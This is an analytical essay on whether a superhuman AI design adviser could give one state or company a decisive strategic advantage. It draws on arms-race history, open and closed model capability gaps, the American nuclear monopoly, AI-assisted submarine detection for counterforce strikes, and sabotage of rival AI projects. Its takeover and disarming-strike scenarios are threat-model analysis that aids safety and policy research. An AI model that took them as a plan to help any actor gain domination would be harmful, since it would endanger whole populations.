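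On one account, copying is easier than inventing only if two conditions are met. The copier must have the laboratories, test sites, factories, skilled staff and experience to use foreign knowledge (its "absorptive capacity"), and that knowledge must spread easily. In 1906 both conditions were often met, since a car maker could start making aircraft engines with much the same machine tools, and one engineer could understand a whole design. A modern fighter, by contrast, requires specialised factories, and its makers' knowledge is hard to write down and divided among thousands of people.

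Combat aircraft have become much more complex. They had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million.

More parts create more ways for parts to conflict. A design with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about 125,000 for an aircraft with 500 parts and about 45 billion for one with 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The tolerances are also much tighter. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

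Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships when *Dreadnought* appeared, and its naval leadership had obstructed research on turbines, the engines that gave the British ship its speed. Germany's first all-big-gun battleships still had piston engines, but by 1910 or 1911 German companies were making good turbines without foreign partners. The German steelmaker Krupp already made armour so strong that 6 inches of it protected about as well as 8 inches of a British maker's. At Jutland the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hitting. Gilli and Gilli conclude that Germany caught up within three to five years.

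In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged China's J-20 stealth fighter inferior to the American F-22, partly because of its engines, even though China had advantages that should have made copying easier. Its economy grew about 32-fold between 1991 and 2017, and its military spending about tenfold. Chinese hackers took roughly 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China examined the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999.

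Farley objected that the two cases are too different to compare. *Dreadnought* combined guns, turbines and armour that already existed, whereas stealth required new research. He thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern equivalent of *Dreadnought*, and China seems to have mastered those more successfully than stealth. The two authors replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the science of stealth was hardly secret, since a Soviet physicist had published a way to reduce radar reflections in 1962. That shows that published science does little for a copier without the industry to apply it, but it does not answer Farley's objection that Germany had an easier weapon to copy.

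The two cases also look different if we compare each lag with the leader's development time. Britain took about two years to design and build *Dreadnought*, and Germany's first equivalent came 2.8 years later, or 1.4 times Britain's development time. American engineers took about 24 years to get the F-22 from early work to service in 2005, and the J-20 entered service 11 years later, or about half the F-22's development time. Advanced weapons now take much longer to develop, so they also take longer to copy. Two cases cannot establish a trend, and the J-20 was not a full equivalent in 2017, but they leave open whether copying has become harder relative to inventing.

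### China's progress since 2019

China has done better since then than Gilli and Gilli's title might suggest. National Security Journal puts its J-20 fleet at more than 300 aircraft. The United States built 187 operational F-22s, although it also flies hundreds of the newer F-35. China has also begun producing the engine that the J-20 had lacked. In November 2025 it commissioned an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, eight years after the US Navy commissioned the first such carrier.

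China's remaining lag is harder to estimate. In The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), the analyst Matt McInnis estimated that Russian help and espionage had cut China's gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. Nobody can check this figure from photographs because, as Gilli and Gilli wrote in War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, a weapon's shape reveals little about its sensors and software, which matter most.

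The US Department of Defense concluded in 2021 that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quotes that finding but adds that copying advanced technology remained difficult for China. China may no longer be copying in some fields. Tollast and Watling (2026), in *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, write that China now builds kinds of weapon with no direct American equivalent, and cite a Chinese satellite that can grab other satellites and move them out of their orbits.

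Gilli and Gilli were right that stealing designs would not let China skip the slow work of development, but that work took less time than many of their readers probably assumed. They were less accurate about simple weapons. In a 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away and that reliable drones were harder to develop than most people thought. The rapid spread of small drones in Ukraine has since contradicted him, although it fits their theory about complexity because those drones are simple.

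### The money and organisation that adoption requires

An army that copies a machine may still be unable to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of each weapon and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational change can include new training, new units and new paths to promotion.

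An innovation that requires only money spreads to any country that can pay for it, but one that requires a great deal of reorganisation spreads slowly even among rich countries. Aircraft carriers require both, because a navy has to pay for the ship and aircraft, train pilots and deck crews for years, and put officers who understand flying in charge. The Soviet Union had as many missiles as the United States by about 1970 but did not commission a carrier for conventional jets until about 1990.

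Gilli and Gilli quote Horowitz as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, but they think the technology itself has become the obstacle. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*. Technical and organizational obstacles probably both matter, and a follower that overcomes the technical ones still has to retrain its forces.

The same requirement applies to the leader. Tollast and Watling count a technology as an advantage only when an army fields enough of it and uses it competently. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using them better. Horowitz expects older organisations to find change harder, so an oracle's owner with a large and successful army might adapt more slowly than a rival with less to unlearn. An oracle could write the training manuals and suggest how to organise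 the units, but it could not make senior officers give up commands that the new weapon had made unnecessary.

### Whether rivals could copy an oracle's design

An oracle might produce designs that no human engineer understands. Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may already contain instructions that seem counterintuitive or incomprehensible to people who did not work on them. Suppose a stolen drawing of the combat helmet specifies an odd ripple inside the shell. A rival whose presses cannot make the ripple cannot know whether it is essential. The rival must buy new presses or test a helmet without the ripple.

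The owner's engineers would have a similar problem whenever their own factory could not follow a specification exactly. They would probably ask the oracle for the reasons behind the specification and keep its answers, which a spy could then steal along with the drawings.

An oracle could also make theft much more useful, because its advice is by nature written down. Gilli and Gilli's argument relies heavily on tacit knowledge, and they quote a remark by former US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". To help inexperienced workers, the oracle's advice must describe every temperature, movement and inspection in detail. Stolen blueprints usually lack these details, so the more fully the advice replaces experience, the more a thief gains by copying it.

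Gilli and Gilli describe a similar change in manufacturing. Skilled craftsmen once kept much of their knowledge in their heads, but the assembly line required managers to break the work into simple, explicit tasks. Ford let writers publish its methods in full, and other industries soon adopted them. Andrea Gilli told Gady that 3D printing could likewise make some parts easier to reproduce, because it records technical details and uses standard machines.

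The owner could limit the damage by giving each factory only the instructions for its own part, though this would make faults that involve several parts harder to diagnose. It could also have the oracle tailor its designs to machines that only the owner's factories had. A thief would then have to adapt the design to different machines, as Tupolev did with the B-29, but a good adviser could do much of that work in days.

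Gilli and Gilli say that even with complete instructions, a copier also needs physical capacity, including test sites, precise machines and workers who have had time to practise. Shipyard workers take six to eight years to reach 90% of full productivity. A superhuman adviser would therefore weaken their argument about tacit knowledge but leave much of their argument about industry intact. They also thought that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition, so assuming a flawless adviser means setting that claim aside.

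### A rival with its own adviser

A rival may not need to steal anything if it soon has an equally good AI adviser. Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

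For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between the two, so the average over many models is more reliable than any single pair.

Other measures suggest a longer gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 open models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It also reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, a task closer to a factory adviser's work. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says that the index has shown gaps of roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1,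 but that it tests models without the software tools they normally use.

These comparisons also leave out models that companies keep private. An owner that never released its oracle might be further ahead than public scores suggest, and keeping it secret would delay rivals' responses. In Grace's summary, Bostrom adds that when progress is accelerating, a project just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. A four-month lead might then mean a much greater difference in ability than it does today.

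Even so, a lag between AI models is not a lag between fielded weapons. Suppose the owner takes *O* years to field a weapon. A rival starts *h* years after the owner and takes *R* years. The rival's lag in fielding, *L*, is:

*L* = *h* + *R* − *O*

In the hypothetical programme, a flawless design let the owner field its weapon in 6 years instead of 12. Suppose the owner flies a prototype in public after 3 years, and the rival gets an equally good adviser 4 months after the owner does.

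| Rival | Starts after | Takes | Lag in fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an adviser, starts at once | 4 months | 6 years | 4 months |
| Has an adviser, waits for the prototype | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Has an adviser, starts at once, lacks some factories | 4 months | 8 years | 2 years 4 months |
| Has an adviser, starts at once, has better factories | 4 months | 5 years | None: fields it 8 months earlier |
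| No adviser, waits, peacetime pace | 3 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| No adviser, waits, Polaris-style urgency | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |

With the same four-month lag in AI, the rival may field its weapon three years after the owner or eight months before it, depending on when the rival starts and which factories it has. Urgency also matters, since the rival in the last row has no adviser but hurries enough to finish only a year behind.

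The rows in which the rival starts at once assume that it chooses the same weapon as the owner without having seen the owner's. Two governments that ask similar advisers similar questions might well get similar answers, but could also order quite different weapons. A rival with a slightly older adviser may not be at a disadvantage if that adviser is already good enough to design the weapon.

A rival's delay in fielding a weapon is closest to its delay in AI when the weapon is mostly software. If both sides already have drones that can run better guidance software, and the rival's AI adviser reaches the leader's level seven months late, the rival fields its response about seven months behind.

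## When a technical lead becomes decisive

A seven-month lead in drone software could win an army several battles, but a decisive lead in Bostrom's sense is much harder to get. The side with the lead would have to build enough of the new weapon before rivals responded, and the weapon would have to work against countries that can retaliate with nuclear missiles.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Winning a battle takes far less, and so does winning a war, because the winner has to defeat only its opponents and may leave their governments in place. A country that can destroy a few of its rival's cities can probably deter an invasion, but it cannot tell the rival how to govern itself. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require much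 more than the threat of destruction, since a dominant power might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

An advantage can also be extremely dangerous without being decisive. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala was writing about AI systems that act for themselves, but an oracle's owner could also gain the power to kill millions of people long before gaining the power to rule the world.

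Members of Grace's reading group discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a possible example of a decisive advantage. A few hundred men with better weapons defeated states of millions, although they owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors. But the Aztecs could not strike Spain, whereas several countries today could destroy an attacker's cities within an hour.

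### The timing condition

Let *R* be the time from first fielding to the quantity that matters, and *D* the delay between first fielding and the rival's reaction. Let *C* be the time the rival then needs to copy the weapon, counter it or attack first, whichever is quickest. The lead can be decisive only if:

*R* < *D* + *C*

The owner can then use its advantage for a period of *D* + *C* − *R*. *D* is negative if the rival reacts before first fielding.

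Suppose a country secretly develops a missile that existing defences cannot stop, and needs 18 months after first fielding it to build enough of them. If a rival discovers the missile only after it has been in service for a year, and then takes three years to field a defence, the first country has 30 months to use its lead. If the rival instead saw a test flight two years before first fielding and started work at once, it would have a defence six months before the first country had enough missiles.

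| Case (all times in months) | *R* | *D* | *C* | *D* + *C* | Time to use the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival notices late | 18 | 12 | 36 | 48 | 30 |
| Rival reacts to a test flight | 18 | −24 | 36 | 12 | None |
| Same, but an oracle halves the time from test flight to fielding | 18 | −12 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Same, and the rival has an oracle that halves *C* | 18 | −12 | 18 | 6 | None |
| Same, but the rival can sabotage the factory in three months | 18 | −12 | 3 | −9 | None |

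An oracle can therefore create a lead without speeding up production, because faster development gives rivals less warning. The lead disappears if the rival gets an oracle too. In the last row, the rival wrecks the factory nine months before the first unit would have received the missile.

In past arms races, determined rivals often caught up within three years, while Ford needed 15 months to go from its first bomber to building 365 a month. Cyber weapons have almost no manufacturing step, so *R* can be close to zero, although the victim may be able to repair its software quickly.

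Even when the condition is met, the lead is decisive only if the owner finishes using the weapon in the time available and the weapon can achieve the owner's aim. A missile that cannot hit the rival's submarines leaves the rival able to retaliate, however many missiles the owner builds.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949. The table gives the size of the American stockpile according to the Department of Energy (1993) and the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

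| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 |

The lists may differ partly because of their dates. The Department of Energy gives its later figures for the end of each fiscal year, which was in June in the 1940s, while NRDC appears to count in December. On both lists, the United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly.

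The United States also had few ways to deliver its atomic bombs. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 B-29s modified to carry them, and these needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet cities. A large team needed about two days to assemble each bomb.

A war plan of December 1948, called Trojan, required 133 atomic bombs for attacks on 70 Soviet cities. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that such an offensive would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought Soviet forces could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

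If the stockpile grew evenly between counts, both lists suggest it passed 133 bombs in about March 1949. *R* for this plan was therefore about three and a half years. The Soviet bomb programme had begun in 1943, so *D* was about minus two and a half years and *C* about six and a half, which add up to four years. The United States had enough bombs for the plan only about five months before the Soviet test, and its officers did not think the plan would force a surrender.

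These figures support the view that the lead was too small to be decisive. A participant in Grace's reading group reached the same conclusion from the Soviet Union's recovery after it lost much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion in 1941 and 1942. He argued that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the country and might have led Stalin to occupy the rest of Europe.

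The opposing view is that the lead was decisive but the United States chose not to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that the country could have used its nuclear monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. One option seriously discussed was to build up the arsenal, threaten a nuclear attack and carry it out if necessary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the government, favoured preventive war. But a surprise attack would have been hard to justify morally or politically, because it would have killed huge numbers of people in a country that was not at war with the United States. In 1946 the American government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

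Which view is right depends partly on the date. The Soviet test did not give Stalin a force that could retaliate against American cities. A Soviet bomber first dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, when the United States had at least 438 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had no bombers that could reach most of America and return until the mid-1950s. If *C* runs until the rival can retaliate, *D* + *C* was roughly ten years, and the United States comfortably met the timing condition. The American lead was probably too small to be decisive until 1949 and strongest in the early 1950s, after the monopoly had ended.

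Even then, destroying Soviet cities would not have given the United States control of the country. The United States might have had to occupy the Soviet Union or inspect it indefinitely to stop it from rebuilding. Another member of the reading group pointed out that a government would probably refuse an even chance of world supremacy or destruction. Reluctance to take risks or kill millions of people therefore affects whether an advantage is decisive in practice.

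Better advice might have strengthened the American position earlier. Annual production rose from four bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949, partly because new designs used scarce nuclear material more efficiently. An oracle could have supplied those designs in 1945 and perhaps shortened *R* by a year or more. The Air Force would still have needed more modified bombers and trained crews.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

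A state that wanted a decisive advantage today would have to deal with nuclear retaliation from the start. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who claims that superintelligence would give a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and that the leading state could destroy a rival's armed forces without heavy casualties.

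Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for a technical lead to become decisive. The leader's military capability must increase in a sudden leap, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. The leader must also be able to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating.

Nuclear powers protect some of their missiles by putting them in hardened silos, whose positions an attacker knows, and others by moving them on trucks or submarines. Submarines are the hardest to find. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how AI-assisted research might overcome these protections in the 2030s. The scenario is fairly close to the oracle case because AI systems help human engineers instead of replacing them.

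Pimpale points out that most nuclear weapons are easy to find in peacetime. Mobile launchers are usually in their garrisons and many submarines are in port, so a surprise attacker would need to find only the few submarines at sea. Better sensors, satellites and underwater drones might locate them, and cheap interceptors could shoot down any missiles that survived. These technologies are known but too expensive or slow to build at the required scale. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost by orders of magnitude, and that a state with a large enough AI lead might need two to five years to prepare.

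As an illustration rather than a forecast of how fast the science of submarine detection might change, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that a century of progress takes place by 2040. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of the class's service life. Researchers are already using AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull and to search for superconductors that would make sensitive detectors practical at higher temperatures. Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed breakthrough in superconductors.

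A country that gained a century of progress in sensor science would also have to build the sensors and put them in the water. The world's oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. A sensor that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching every ocean would take about 4.6 million sensors, ignoring overlaps. With a range of 50 kilometres, it would take about 46,000. Better design could therefore cut the number of sensors needed a hundredfold, provided that a detectable signal travelled that far.

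A technical lead may not become decisive. In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, grants that AI could improve sensors dramatically, but argues that physics limits how much information about a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater. An oracle could extract more from a weak signal, but could not recover one lost in the noise. LawAI adds that nuclear weapons are not networked and attackers cannot hack them directly, although they might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. It also expects countries to strengthen their arsenals if they see the danger coming.

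The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. Pimpale writes that in the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. A secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Retaliatory forces have therefore sometimes been more vulnerable than their owners hoped. But the Soviet Union built quieter submarines, partly with accurate milling machines bought from Japan, and the United States never attempted such a strike.

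Mobile missiles on land may be easier to find than submarines. Pimpale expects satellites and automated image analysis to locate most of these missiles even after they leave their garrisons. Defenders could respond fairly quickly with tunnels and decoys.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

An attacker that destroyed 95% of a rival's nuclear weapons could still lose several cities. Suppose a rival has four submarines at sea, each with 16 single-warhead missiles, and any submarine that survives fires them all. Pimpale puts current American defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. An attacker with enough interceptors to fire four at every missile would have about a 96% chance of stopping any one missile, but only about a 50% chance of stopping all 16 from one submarine.

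| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all four | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% | 91% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% |

Even with a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, the attacker would have a 9% chance of losing at least one city. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk having a major American city destroyed to do so. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war might accept more losses.

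The calculation also assumes that each failure is independent. If every sensor misread the same unusual sea conditions, all four submarines could escape. The attacker could test each kind of sensor and interceptor, but could not rehearse the whole attack against the rival's real forces. An oracle could eliminate equipment faults and calculate the odds correctly from the available information, but it could not know about a submarine base or a stock of warheads that the rival had kept hidden.

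The attack would also require large-scale production. Pimpale envisions about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Building them in two years would require about 4,200 a month, plus the rockets to launch them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar objection to decisive advantages in general, that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics may prevent AI from producing them quickly enough.

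The rival could take countermeasures much more quickly than it could copy the attacker's interceptors. It could send more submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons within days or weeks, so *C* might be a few weeks while *R* was several years. The attacker could avoid this only if the rival stayed unaware of the danger until the attacker had enough interceptors, so *D* would have to be almost as long as *R*, or longer. Pimpale suggests disguising the weapons in orbit as ordinary satellites, but acknowledges that a single spy could expose the plan.

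Pimpale answers that the side with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise new ones. The attacker may be able to design responses that quickly, but it would then have to build and launch them, while the defender would only have to move submarines it already had. Pimpale also estimates that America currently leads China in AI by about seven months, much less than the two to five years of preparation. The lead would have to grow considerably, which Pimpale thinks could happen if the leader's AI sped up its own development.

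Retaliation by a nuclear power with only a few missiles and no submarines at sea would be much easier to prevent than retaliation by the United States, Russia or China. An oracle's owner might therefore be able to disarm a weak nuclear state long before it could threaten a strong one. That would give the owner a very large military advantage, but it would not amount to world domination.

### Attacking before the weapon exists

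A rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat of sabotage will stop states from trying. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* sets out the same proposal and urges the United States to make clear that it would retaliate against any rival's destabilising AI project.

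Whether the rival would really attack depends on how it compares the risks. Let *q* be the probability that waiting leads to domination, *V* the loss if that happens, *s* the probability that sabotage prevents it, and *A* the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. Attacking is better than waiting if:

*A* < *s* × *q* × *V*

If *V* is 100, *A* is 30 and *s* is 0.6, the rival should attack only if it puts the probability of domination above 50%. Pruet and colleagues make a similar point without numbers. If AI brings gradual benefits, a country that has fallen behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, that country has a much stronger incentive to attack. A country is also less likely to attack if it believes it still has time to respond.

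The slow physical steps therefore have two opposite effects for an oracle's owner. They give rivals more time to attack factories and test sites, but also more time to build a defence, which makes an attack less necessary. If both sides know that a new weapon will take five years to produce in quantity, the rival can usually wait to see whether it works.

Sabotage might also fail to stop an oracle's owner. Once the engineers have complete drawings and process instructions, they could keep working from them even if a rival destroyed the data centre. They would lose the oracle's help in diagnosing test failures, and might struggle to adapt a design they did not fully understand. The rival would have to attack the data centre early, before it knew what the oracle had designed, or attack the factories later, at greater risk of war. If the design work stayed secret, the rival might not know when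 to act.

Katzke and Futerman use the danger of pre-emption to argue against racing at all. They argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or think they can win. People who favour racing assume that governments understand the stakes, so the first case contradicts their own argument. Such a large project probably cannot be kept secret, and if rivals think they can win, victory is far from certain. A rival might also judge, perhaps wrongly, that it could keep a limited attack on data centres and chip factories from escalating into nuclear war.

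Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected others to. An agreement with reliable inspections could then prevent a race. Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on the threat of sabotage. Both approaches require states to detect a dangerous project early, and an oracle that only produced designs might be harder to distinguish from an ordinary commercial AI system than Katzke and Futerman assume.

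A company that owned an oracle would also have to worry about its own government. Christiano wrote in a comment in Grace's reading group that he thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize the world's resources itself. Even without matching the oracle's designs, a government could use its existing police and soldiers to take control of the company's offices, factories and staff.
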